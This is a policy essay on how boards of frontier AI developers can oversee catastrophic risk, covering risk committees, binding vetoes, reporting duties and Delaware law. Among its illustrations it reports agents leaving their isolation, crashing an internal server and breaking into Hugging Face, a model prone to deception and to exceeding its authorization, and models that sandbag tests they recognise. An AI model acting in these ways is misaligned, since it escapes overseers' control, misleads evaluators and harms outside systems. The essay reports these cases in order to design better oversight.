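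For two decades shareholders almost never won claims that directors had failed to oversee a company. Then Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, let a shareholder's suit go ahead. According to the complaint, managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, but the board had no food-safety committee, did not regularly discuss the subject and did not require managers to pass such reports on. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers had briefed directors on operations. Strine found this insufficient because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

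Boeing's directors lost a similar motion in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The court found that the complaint described a board with no committee responsible for aircraft safety, no regular safety discussion, and no requirement that managers report safety problems to it. In 2022 a judge approved a settlement in which insurers paid the company $237.5 million. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to keep at least three such directors. It agreed to separate the posts of chair and chief executive, publish yearly reports on safety improvements, and appoint an ombudsperson for employees who do certification work on the regulator's behalf.

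In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The next month an expert panel that Congress had ordered found that Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its staff were disconnected on safety culture, and that some employees hesitated to report problems because they feared retaliation. One accident does not prove that the settlement failed, and an ombudsperson for certification staff could hardly have helped a mechanic who fitted panels. But many workers still did not trust the reporting channels they had, even though Boeing had built one to the board.

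A frontier developer's board would struggle to argue that catastrophic risk is not mission critical, so it should have a reporting system and minutes that show directors used it. The duty requires little more. A bad system can satisfy it, only shareholders can sue, and the damages go to the company. Courts have also been more reluctant to punish directors for missing a business risk than for missing a breach of law. In 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors should have seen the danger in subprime mortgages.

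SB 53 narrows that last gap. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that breaking one's own framework can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The fine is trivial for companies of this size, but the law may have a larger effect by making a skipped safety test a legal violation rather than a business judgement. Directors face more personal risk if they ignore legal violations. Since a 2023 ruling about McDonald's, officers of Delaware companies also have a duty to report upward any serious warning signs in their own area, so a risk officer who keeps quiet could be liable too.

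The European Union has come closest to prescribing a structure. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code's eighth commitment, as Gomez and colleagues summarise it, a signatory must assign responsibility for checking whether it handles systemic risk adequately, and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The company may choose who does the checking, such as an internal audit team, an outside firm or a committee, and a weak choice might still comply.

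### How the developers score

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% overall and 20% on governance. These are the results for the two criteria most closely related to the board.

| Developer | Internal audit | Board risk committee | Governance overall |
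|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% | 49% |
| G42 | 25% | 10% or less | 38% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 90% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% or less | 25% |
| Naver | 0% | 90% | 18% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% or less | 16% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% or less | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% or less | 12% |
| Nvidia, Amazon, Magic, Cohere | 0% | 10% or less | 7% to 23% |

No developer did well on both board oversight and auditing. OpenAI and Naver described a committee of directors with real authority but no auditors to report to it, while Microsoft mentioned auditors but no board committee. All 12 developers scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish without interference. In its dealings with METR, Anthropic kept the right to interfere.

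A company that copied its peers' best practice on every governance criterion would score 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers have not adopted governance methods that banks and airlines have used for years, whereas methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. If so, better reporting to the board is among the easiest improvements to make.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do. Microsoft and Google are listed companies with large audit departments that may examine AI even if their frameworks don't mention it. OpenAI scored 90% for board oversight, but that oversight did not visibly help the two employees whose emails went unheeded. Companies also revise their frameworks, and Anthropic replaced its own during the study, so its scores may already be out of date.

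### A one-page quarterly report

The chief risk officer would write the page below and send it to every director and safety trustee within ten working days of the quarter's end. Managers could attach comments but not edit it. The thresholds and deadlines are starting points.

| Item | What the page states | Directors hear early if | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models | Every frontier model in training, internal use or release, and who approved each step | A new model or major product is due for release, or staff use a model before its tests are complete | 14 days before release; 24 hours for internal use |
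| 2. Dangerous capabilities | Latest result, its likely range and the framework's threshold | The range reaches the threshold, or the central estimate is within 20% of it | 3 days |
| 3. Tests | Any test that staff skipped, shortened or changed | It concerns a model due for release | Before release |
| 4. Waivers | Number open, who granted them, end dates | One passes its end date | 3 days |
| 5. Incidents | Escapes from test environments, thefts, monitoring failures | A model reaches an outside system, or somebody switches monitoring off | 24 hours |
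| 6. Staff concerns | A one-line summary of each, with its age and the response | One accuses an executive, or is unresolved after 30 days | 24 hours; 3 days |
| 7. Audit | Findings that managers have not fixed on time | One is 60 days overdue | 3 days |
| 8. Outside evaluators | Their conclusions and any redactions | They dispute a threshold or lose access | 3 days |

The officer must fill in every line, writing "none" where there is nothing to report, so that leaving out a problem is a false statement rather than an oversight. The chief executive and the risk officer should both sign, just as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts. If an item contains an accusation against either signer, the head of internal audit should send it straight to the independent directors.

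The early notices matter more than the quarterly page, because major models come out only slightly more than a quarter apart. The first item would have given OpenAI's directors two weeks' notice of ChatGPT, if "major product" covered a research preview. A drafter should define that term by the number of people who could use the product, since managers can call a launch whatever they like. The emails about monitoring would have reached directors after 30 days, because the executives had replied without resolving the concern. A speed-up estimate of 1.97 against a threshold of two would have triggered a notice under the second item, however the company worded its public report.

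A 20% margin will produce false alarms, and directors who receive one every week will stop reading them. The board should review the thresholds once a year, and the risk officer should be able to propose changes but not make them. The company has to separately give directors the power to stop a release, because receiving the notice does not give them that power.

Figures can also seem more precise than they are. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that there is no clear-cut way to test their safety. Nine of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored did not commit to looking for unidentified kinds of risk. The page should therefore end with two sentences in the risk officer's own words, naming the danger that worries him or her most among those the eight items don't measure.

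## Giving a risk committee a binding veto

Directors may learn from a quarterly report that a model has failed a test, but managers could still release it. To block the release, directors need a binding veto, which managers cannot override. Drafters usually give this power to a board risk committee, a group of directors who oversee the company's most serious risks. Many committees with "safety" in their names have no such power, so a drafter should check whether managers can proceed when the committee objects.

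### Advising, reviewing and blocking

An advisory body gives managers an opinion that they can ignore. A reviewing body examines a decision and makes a recommendation to whoever has the final say, who may have to respond. A blocking body can stop the decision.

Fan and Nguyen propose a reviewing body. They want states to amend their company law to require AI startups to have a safety committee of three independent directors, all AI safety experts from universities, AI laboratories or other companies. Because people in venture capital tend to know one another, they suggest that the investors' trade association publish a list of willing candidates. The committee would recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require regular safety audits and set up a way to hold managers to the framework. Fan and Nguyen accept that this would burden companies that need all their money to build models,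 but think the danger justifies it.

The proposed committee could not stop a release. It is modelled on the committees that listed companies must have, but it lacks a power that audit committees hold by the proposal's own account, which is to approve all of the outside auditors' work in advance. A safety committee of equal strength would at least choose the company's outside evaluators. Members of the proposed committee would study AI's risks and benefits "to the corporation" and work for the benefit of shareholders, so they would consider harm to outsiders only where it also affected the company. A law about startups would also not cover Google and Meta.

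Two American nuclear safety agencies each have one of these stronger powers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) draws on both to design a board for a hypothetical government project to build AI that matches people at every mental task. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees America's nuclear weapons plants. The Department of Energy must let it in and respond to its recommendations, but may reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes binding rules for civilian reactors, and nobody can run one without its licence.

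| Body | Power | What happens if it objects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group | Advises | The chief executive or a delegate can go ahead |
| Fan and Nguyen's committee | Reviews | The full board decides |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Reviews | The department must answer, but may refuse |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Blocks | The release stops |
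| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Blocks | The reactor cannot run |

A duty to answer the committee is a useful fallback where a company will not accept a veto. It forces managers to put their reasons for rejecting the committee's advice in writing, which will be uncomfortable if the reason is the release schedule.

### What OpenAI's committee can stop

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. The following February, OpenAI (2025) said the committee oversaw major releases and could delay one until safety concerns were resolved. The committee's powers became firmer that October, when the California Attorney General (2025) made them part of a memorandum with OpenAI as a condition of not objecting to the company's restructuring.

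Under the memorandum, the committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation, and the company must sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On these matters, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives everything its directors receive, including any further information about safety.

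The power to go beyond the thresholds matters because a company writes them in advance, for dangers it has already thought of. OpenAI's framework sets critical thresholds for biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research. A model that ignored the limits of its instructions might cross none of these thresholds, and a committee that only checked compliance would have to approve it.

Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee. It is hard to judge from outside how active that role is. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions count as relating to safety and security. Under the memorandum, the committee oversees "model development and deployment" but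 has express power to halt only releases, so it is unclear whether it could forbid a training run or internal use.

The campaign also found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, although its members are part-time directors. At the Musk trial, a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit employed anyone to do AI safety research. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company "ensures safety". His answer fairly describes where the researchers work, but it is odd coming from the chair of a board that is supposed to be able to overrule the company.

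### Whether anyone has used a veto

Kolter gave the best evidence at the same trial, in May 2026. He testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that many other times it had asked for more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back. He did not say which models were involved, and Not For Private Gain gives no details of when or why the committee acted.

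A committee has held up releases at a frontier developer, but there is no known case of one stopping a release managers were determined to make. The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee, or that it asks only for delays they will accept. The informal delays are more useful to someone drafting a veto. Part-time directors will probably withhold approval until the data arrive more readily than they will declare a model dangerous, because withholding approval requires no accusation or vote. This works only if the release cannot go ahead without their approval.

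OpenAI's best-known halt came four months later, on 28 September 2026, when it announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that the company's researchers had raised the concerns. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones.

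Neither the Associated Press nor Jackson names who made the decision or mentions the committee. Jain announced the decision but may not have made it. If OpenAI followed its published procedure, its internal advisory group made a recommendation and Sam Altman or his delegate decided. The committee may have pressed for the halt in private, as it had with earlier models, but nothing public shows that it did. The case is therefore good evidence that managers will sometimes stop a model themselves, but it doesn't tell us anything about the veto.

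Stopping the model was expensive for OpenAI. It announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, and Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, and managers who stop a model voluntarily can restart it without anyone's approval. A binding veto is meant for cases where managers disagree with a risk committee that considers a model dangerous.

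### What banks and NASA tried

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told the Federal Reserve to require risk committees at large publicly traded bank holding companies, each with at least one member who has managed risk at a large, complex firm. Congress raised the threshold from $10 billion in assets to $50 billion in 2018. The Fed's rules require the committee to have an independent chair, meet at least quarterly and approve the bank's risk policies, but they do not require it to approve individual loans or trades. Similar rules for an AI developer would create a committee that approves the safety framework and then monitors how managers apply it.

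That arrangement did not prevent the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. The bank had a risk committee but went without a chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. The Federal Reserve's review found that managers had not given the board adequate information about the bank's risks, that directors had not held managers to account, and that the Fed's own supervisors were also at fault.

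Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli's 2013 study of the largest American bank holding companies is more encouraging. They scored the strength and independence of each bank's risk management, using measures such as the chief risk officer's rank, that officer's pay relative to the chief executive's, and how often the board's risk committee met. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, a smaller risk of extreme losses and better returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with a smaller risk of extreme losses in the next.

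Banks chose how much to spend on risk management, so a cautious culture could explain both the high scores and the small losses. The index also did not measure whether anyone held a veto. The results do suggest that a senior risk officer and a committee that meets often are worth having. This contrasts with the earlier finding that banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk, though those experts, unlike a risk officer, were not paid to object.

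NASA built something closer to a veto. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing seven astronauts, investigators found that managers had made engineers prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the managers should have had to prove it was safe. They recommended an independent technical authority with its own budget to control the technical requirements and approve every waiver. NASA's version gives senior engineering, safety and medical officials the power to withhold approval. A project manager who disagrees can appeal up the hierarchy, as far as the agency's administrator.

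In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both refused to endorse the launch of the shuttle Discovery, because foam might break off its fuel tank as it had on Columbia. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. They accepted this partly because the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station, and Discovery flew safely that July. One safe flight does not show that Griffin was right about the odds. But everybody knew who objected, who overruled them and why. Nobody outside OpenAI can say the same about GPT-6.1 Astra. An AI company's chief executive would be a worse final judge than Griffin, who had no money to gain from a launch.

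### One objection or two

Requiring fewer objections for a veto stops more dangerous models but also more safe ones. Suppose a committee has three members, and each independently objects to a dangerous model 70% of the time and to a safe one 10% of the time. If a veto takes two objections, the committee stops 78.4% of dangerous models (0.7³, or 34.3%, when all three object, plus 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%, when exactly two do) and 2.8% of safe ones. If one objection is enough, a dangerous model gets through only when all three members miss it, so the committee stops 97.3% of dangerous models, but also 27.1% of safe ones.

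The better rule depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose five out of 100 models are dangerous. Holding a model for six months costs the company $10 billion and gives engineers time to fix it. Releasing a dangerous model carries the one-in-a-hundred chance of a $5 trillion disaster from the earlier example, an expected loss of $50 billion. Holding a dangerous model therefore saves an expected $40 billion after the cost of the delay, while holding a safe one wastes $10 billion.

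The committee could also use a two-stage rule. One objection would delay release for two weeks of further tests, after which two members would have to object to block it. Suppose the tests raise each member's chance of objecting to a dangerous model to 90% and lower the chance of objecting to a safe one to 5%, and that members judge the new results afresh.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Safe models held | Net benefit over 100 models |
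|---|---|---|---|
| All three must object | 34.3% | 0.1% | $68 billion |
| Two must object | 78.4% | 2.8% | $130 billion |
| One objection is enough | 97.3% | 27.1% | A loss of $63 billion |
| One objection buys two weeks, then two must object | 94.6% | 27.1% for two weeks, 0.2% for six months | $168 billion |

On these invented figures, the single-member veto is worse than having no committee, because it holds up about 26 safe models to catch fewer than five dangerous ones. If the chance of disaster were one in ten, it would do clearly better than the two-vote rule. The two-stage rule does best in both cases, because its false alarms last only two weeks and so do little harm.

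All of this assumes the members judge independently, which they won't, because they read the same safety report, often hear the same presentation, and may defer to whoever knows most. Suppose the three effectively share one opinion in half the cases and judge separately in the other half.

| How often members share one opinion | Two must object: caught / false alarms | One is enough: caught / false alarms |
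|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.4% / 2.8% | 97.3% / 27.1% |
| Half the time | 74.2% / 6.4% | 83.7% / 18.6% |
| Always | 70% / 10% | 70% / 10% |

When committee members share the same judgment, the two-vote rule misses more dangers and raises more false alarms. Under the single-member rule, shared judgment reduces false alarms, but only because the extra members no longer add independent judgment. In the last row of the table, three directors judge no better than one.

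Committee members are most likely to make the same mistake because they share the same evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a model may recognise when people are testing it and deliberately underperform. If 30% of dangerous models do this, every member will see clean test results for those models, and no voting rule will help. Members need different evidence as much as different backgrounds. One could receive the outside evaluator's raw results, another could interview the staff who ran the tests, and all three could write down their votes before they talk to each other.

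### The clause, step by step

A company that has a chief risk officer answering to the board and safety trustees outside it might use the following charter clause. The numbers are starting points.

1. Managers need the committee's approval before they train a model with more than twice the effective compute of any it has approved, let staff use a new model, give a model access to more systems or data, release it, or weaken a safeguard. They also need it to restart work that a safety pause has stopped for more than 24 hours.
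2. The chief risk officer decides whether a decision is covered, and any committee member can call in one that the officer has let pass.
3. At least 14 days beforehand, managers submit a written case that the step is safe. The risk officer and an outside evaluator each send the members their own assessment.
4. Approval takes two of the three members' votes, however many attend. Members record their votes before discussion.
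5. One objection holds the decision for 14 days, once, while the company runs the tests the objector asks for.
6. If the committee has not voted by the deadline, the decision does not go ahead. After 30 days of silence, alternates who have passed the same screening replace the members who have not voted.
7. Any technical employee can pause a training run or the internal use of a model for one hour. The risk officer can extend the pause to 24 hours, one committee member to 14 days, and the committee for as long as it sees fit.
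8. Managers can appeal to the safety trustees, who can overturn a refusal only if the committee broke its own rules or had no evidence for its view. The model stays blocked during the appeal, and the company publishes both sides' reasons without the dangerous details.

The list of covered decisions follows Hastings-Woodhouse, who would require the technical team to present its safety case before and after the main training run, before internal deployment, and whenever a model gains new permissions. Release is added to her list because her project is not a business. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, so a company cannot avoid review by using better algorithms on the same chips. When she wrote, OpenAI's framework called for new tests at each doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at each fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's at each sixfold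 increase.

Managers should not choose which decisions the veto covers, as Mira Murati's testimony about the lawyers' supposed clearance at OpenAI illustrates. A risk officer appointed by the board is harder to bypass. Letting committee members call in decisions themselves guards against the officer being wrong or under pressure.

A company also needs to write down in advance how it will respond when a model reaches a threshold. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model the company had rated Critical for hacking ability, and that it therefore required stronger safeguards during development and before release. Two days later the company released it, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI's framework was meant to set out the safeguards for a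 Critical model before one existed, but did not. The protections may have been good, but a committee asked to approve them had no agreed standard to judge them by. The clause should therefore bar approval at any threshold for which the company has not yet written a standard.

### How strong a safety case to demand

The evidence rule is the hardest to get right. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by tests, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear regulators require reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown is expected less than once in 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the same burden of proof for AI, but admits that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more capable than today's. She concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

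A single government project can accept that conclusion more easily than a company can. If the clause required proof to nuclear standards, the committee would have to block every new frontier model while rivals without a committee carried on. If it required only managers' best judgment, the committee would approve everything. A workable middle course is to compare each new model with the last one the committee approved. Managers would have to show that the new model adds no serious danger, or that a tested safeguard covers whatever it adds. Because small increases in danger can add up to a large one, the committee should also make a full assessment from scratch once a year.

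Hastings-Woodhouse would have the board use simple majorities for reversible decisions, such as approving a new test, and a supermajority for consequential ones, such as internal deployment or resuming training after a pause. On a committee of three, the two thresholds are the same, because two votes are both a majority and two-thirds. On a committee of five, any two members can block under a two-thirds rule. If they judge independently with the same accuracy as before, they catch 96.9% of dangerous models and wrongly stop 8.1% of safe ones. These rates are a strong argument for five seats if a company can find five people without ties to it.

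The committee's silence counts as refusal, which gives managers a reason to answer the requests for data that Kolter described. If silence meant approval, managers could submit a 300-page case just before a holiday and wait. Because a committee could also block a model by never meeting, the clause brings in alternates after 30 days. They should come from a list that the company settles long before any dispute.

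### Stopping work in an emergency

A committee of part-time directors cannot react within minutes, so the people working on the model need a way to stop training quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse points to Toyota, where anyone on a production line can pull a cord to stop it, and to building site rules that let workers refuse dangerous work. Under her proposal, an employee who suspects an imminent danger contacts a duty officer, who can halt the training run alone. The duty officer has no contact with the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people. A written justification follows within the hour, and longer pauses need more senior approval.

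She acknowledges that an employee could use the brake for sabotage. The one-hour limit keeps the damage small. Alternatively, staff could only request a pause, and the risk team would have to review the request quickly. Even a quick review is too slow if the danger develops in minutes, but a company that is more worried about sabotage than escape may still prefer this option.

The events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 are a hard test for the clause. Not For Private Gain reports that in May staff noticed AI agents exchanging messages when they were supposed to be isolated from one another, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The agents then regained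 access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July.

A veto over releases would have done nothing, because OpenAI was not releasing these models. The staff brake would have helped only if somebody had seen the danger, and in May and June nobody did. The restart rule might have prevented the attack. If the risk officer had paused the evaluations after the crash on 4 July, and a committee member had extended the pause beyond a day, the committee would have had to approve restarting them, and somebody would have had to explain in writing what the agents had been doing. The three outsiders on the committee might still have accepted a poor explanation. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI told its own committee anything before the attack, though the company has said the committee is overseeing the investigation.

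The example also shows that the clause is too narrow. It covers training and internal use, and managers could argue that an evaluation is neither. A drafter should add any testing of a model for dangerous abilities that takes place outside a sealed environment.

### Too much power, or too little

Jackson's objection to OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra applies to any company veto. He thinks OpenAI made the right decision, but he calls it "negligent and naive" to rely on a private company to make it, because each developer gains from having the best model on the market and those behind gain most from ignoring the danger. He wants governments to assess models before release. A committee does not answer that objection, but it sees a model in training, months before a regulator that examined only releases would, so it can act sooner.

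Others will worry that three unelected people could hold up a technology worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit her board to technical safety and keep it out of decisions about how the country uses AI or negotiates with rivals. A company committee needs the same limit. It should be able to refuse a model that helps people make weapons or escapes its controls, but have no say over a model's politics, price or customers. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that safety and strategy can't be cleanly separated, because fear of a competitor can change how much risk people will accept. Committee members will feel that fear too, so the clause lets them see the safety case but not the sales forecast.

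A more likely failure is that the committee has a veto and never uses it. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's committee in September, wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously its other members took the risk of losing control of AI. He and Kolter also have some separation from the business that their colleagues lack, since Christiano attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, according to Stokel-Walker. Two such members could form a majority on a committee of three, provided that nobody who wants the model released can first replace them or abolish the committee, but a Delaware board can ordinarily do both by resolution.

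## Making a design legally binding

If a board can replace or abolish its risk committee by resolution, the committee's veto lasts only as long as most directors want it. A drafter can make the veto harder to remove by putting it in the company's bylaws, its certificate of incorporation (charter), a contract, an agreement with a state attorney general, or a statute.

| Instrument | Who can change it | Who can sue | What a court can order | How long it lasts |
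|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | A majority of directors, on the same day | In practice nobody, once directors repeal it | Very little | Until the next resolution |
| Bylaws | Shareholders, and directors if the certificate allows | Shareholders | A halt to the act, or a ruling that it is invalid | Until an amendment |
| Certificate | Directors and shareholders together, plus any class of shares whose special rights would suffer | Shareholders, and sometimes Delaware's attorney general | The same | Until an amendment or a merger |
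| Contract | The parties | The parties, and anyone to whom they give rights | Performance or damages | Its agreed term |
| Agreement with an attorney general | Both sides | The attorney general | Performance | Its agreed term |
| Statute | The legislature | Whoever the statute names | Fines, orders or both | Until repeal, or until a federal law overrides a state one |

Drafters can easily overlook the right to sue. Delaware's Supreme Court held in 2008 that directors cannot sue on a company's behalf merely because they are directors. Safety directors who are barred from owning shares would therefore have no ordinary way to take a chief executive to court for ignoring them. Someone else needs the right to sue, and a trust that holds a single share with no claim on profits, as Anthropic's trust does, can have it.

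### What a Delaware board can give away

Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, directors manage a company unless its certificate assigns that role to someone else, and a board committee consists only of directors, who exercise power the board delegates to it. The alternates in the model veto clause would therefore have to be directors too. For the same reason, OpenAI's safety committee, which belongs to the nonprofit, needs a contract to have authority over the commercial company's decisions.

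The certificate of incorporation can do much more than a resolution. Any extra votes it gives to some directors count on committees too. On a board of seven, three safety directors with two votes each would outvote the other four by six to four. If one class of shares elects those directors, only that class can remove them without cause. The certificate can also make a rule depend on an outside body's decision, as the Delaware Code allows for most certificate provisions. A company could bar itself from releasing a model until a named laboratory had certified a test.

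Bylaws are a poor place for a binding veto. In another 2008 case, Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that a bylaw may not commit directors to a decision that their fiduciary duties might forbid. Putting the veto in the certificate of incorporation avoids most of this problem, but a merger can remove rights that an ordinary amendment could not. The certificate should therefore require the trustees' consent to any change made "by merger or otherwise". OpenAI's nonprofit has such a right over changes that would specifically harm its special shares.

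A certificate could also state that the company has no power to release a model its committee has refused. Under the Delaware Code, a shareholder can ask a court to stop a company from doing something it lacks the power to do, and Delaware's attorney general can sue to stop "unauthorized business". The provision might therefore let a public official enforce the committee's veto, though this would be a new use of the rule.

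### The Moelis ruling and the amendment

In 2014 the investment bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement with its founder, chief executive and chairman, Ken Moelis. According to Milbank's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rejects Validity of New Wave Stockholder Agreement Terms*, the company needed his approval before taking various actions, and its board had to recommend his nominees for most directorships. A pension fund that owned shares sued nine years later. In February 2024 Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster held many of the terms void because they took away authority that the law reserves for directors. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026) notes that he accepted that the same terms would have been valid in the company's certificate of incorporation.

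A trust's contractual right to approve releases could have failed for the same reason. But Delaware's legislature amended the law within months. A company may now contract with current or prospective shareholders not to take certain actions, or to get the consent of named people or bodies before taking them. The contract cannot contradict the certificate or include terms that would be unlawful in the certificate.

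In January 2026 the state's Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision, holding that the fund had sued too late (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). The terms were voidable rather than void because the certificate could lawfully have contained them, and a long delay can defeat a challenge to a voidable term. The court did not decide whether the terms were valid, and the amendment does not apply retroactively. An old contract is therefore less secure than a new one, at least until the time for challenging it has passed.

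Under the amendment, the other party to the contract should own at least one share. An ethics board without shares cannot itself be that party under the new provision, but a contract with a shareholder can require the company to get the board's consent. The amendment is just as useful to investors. A chip supplier that bought shares could demand the right to approve any delay in training. The certificate should therefore state that no contract may limit the safety veto, because a court will not enforce a contract that contradicts the certificate.

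### Whose law governs the board

American courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs, meaning the relations among the company and its directors, officers and shareholders. Otherwise a company operating in 50 states could face 50 sets of rules on how to elect its board. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, but Delaware law governs their boards.

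California has tried to get around this rule. One of its statutes applies some of the state's governance rules to companies that are incorporated elsewhere but do most of their business in California and have mostly Californian shareholders. Delaware's Supreme Court refused in 2005 to apply that statute to a vote in a Delaware company. In 2018 California required listed companies with headquarters in the state to have women on their boards. A state judge struck down that law in 2022 because it treated people differently by sex, without deciding whether California could regulate the boards of Delaware companies.

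A California law that reserved board seats for safety directors would invite the same dispute. The state has a stronger legal position when it regulates conduct, for example by forbidding releases that no independent body has approved. It can also make the structure a condition of a benefit, as it did when it offered utilities a safety certificate. Protecting people from retaliation looks safer too. In *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), a California court applied California law to a claim by a Delaware company's former chief executive, who alleged that the company had forced him out for complaining about possible illegality. A petition published by the San Francisco Foundation cites the case in arguing that California could police OpenAI's charitable assets.

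Delaware could require companies incorporated there to have safety committees, but a company that disliked the rule could reincorporate in another state, as Tesla did in Texas in 2024. Congress can override state law, as it did with audit committees in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and companies cannot avoid federal law by moving to another state. A federal agency has less freedom. In 1990 an appeals court struck down an SEC rule on shareholders' voting rights because Congress had not clearly authorised it. Congress should therefore put any federal rule on boards in the statute itself or expressly tell an agency to write one.

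### The terms OpenAI accepted

California secured conditions on OpenAI's boards without passing a new law. OpenAI began as a charity, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have objected to its 2025 restructuring. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California supervises charitable assets in the state even if the charity is incorporated elsewhere. OpenAI agreed to conditions that the California legislature might not have been able to impose on a Delaware company. This method will not work on Anthropic because it was never a charity.

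Besides the safety committee's veto, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) covers the nonprofit's power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or create other shares that can vote for directors. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, and the company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year. Within a year of the restructuring, a second director besides Kolter had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 appears to meet that condition, about a month before the deadline.

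The agreement has no expiry date and ends only if both sides consent in writing. The superior court in San Francisco hears disputes. These terms make the agreement more durable than most documents that could contain a veto, but it has five weaknesses.

1. Only the nonprofit and the attorney general are parties. The company that builds the models did not sign on its own behalf, so California might have to act through the nonprofit to enforce the terms against it.
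2. There is no clause on remedies. A judge could probably order the nonprofit to perform, but the agreement sets no penalty for a breach.
3. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a cut in its own power over the board. The attorney general gets time to go to court, not a right to refuse.
4. The nonprofit's control lasts only while it holds its special class of shares, and its own board may decide to give them up.
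5. The committee's general oversight powers come from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024. The memorandum promises that the committee will keep its power to halt releases, but it also requires notice of "any material changes" to the committee's authority, which suggests that changes are possible.

The fifth weakness is the most serious for a drafter, because a long-lasting agreement may protect very little if it refers to a resolution that is easily amended. The memorandum should have stated the committee's powers in full and required the attorney general's consent to reduce them.

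For monitoring, senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. The office can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review the changes that require 21 days' notice. It has no equivalent budget for checking whether the safety committee sees test results. A drafter should add that budget and a duty to report serious incidents within days.

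Ellen Aprill, the tax-law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the public better than earlier plans, under which the nonprofit would mostly have made grants. But she worries that outsiders can hardly tell how well the arrangement works, because OpenAI has to publish so little. The overlap between the two boards adds to that worry. Not For Private Gain also wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive a stock market listing, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner.

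OpenAI began as a nonprofit that two states regulate, so it cannot easily remove its mission guardians. Fried and Reiter therefore worry that the guardians' power may be too permanent. Permanence is valuable only if the people in power use that power well, so an agreement without an end date should at least provide for a review, perhaps every five years.

### Enforcement since the restructuring

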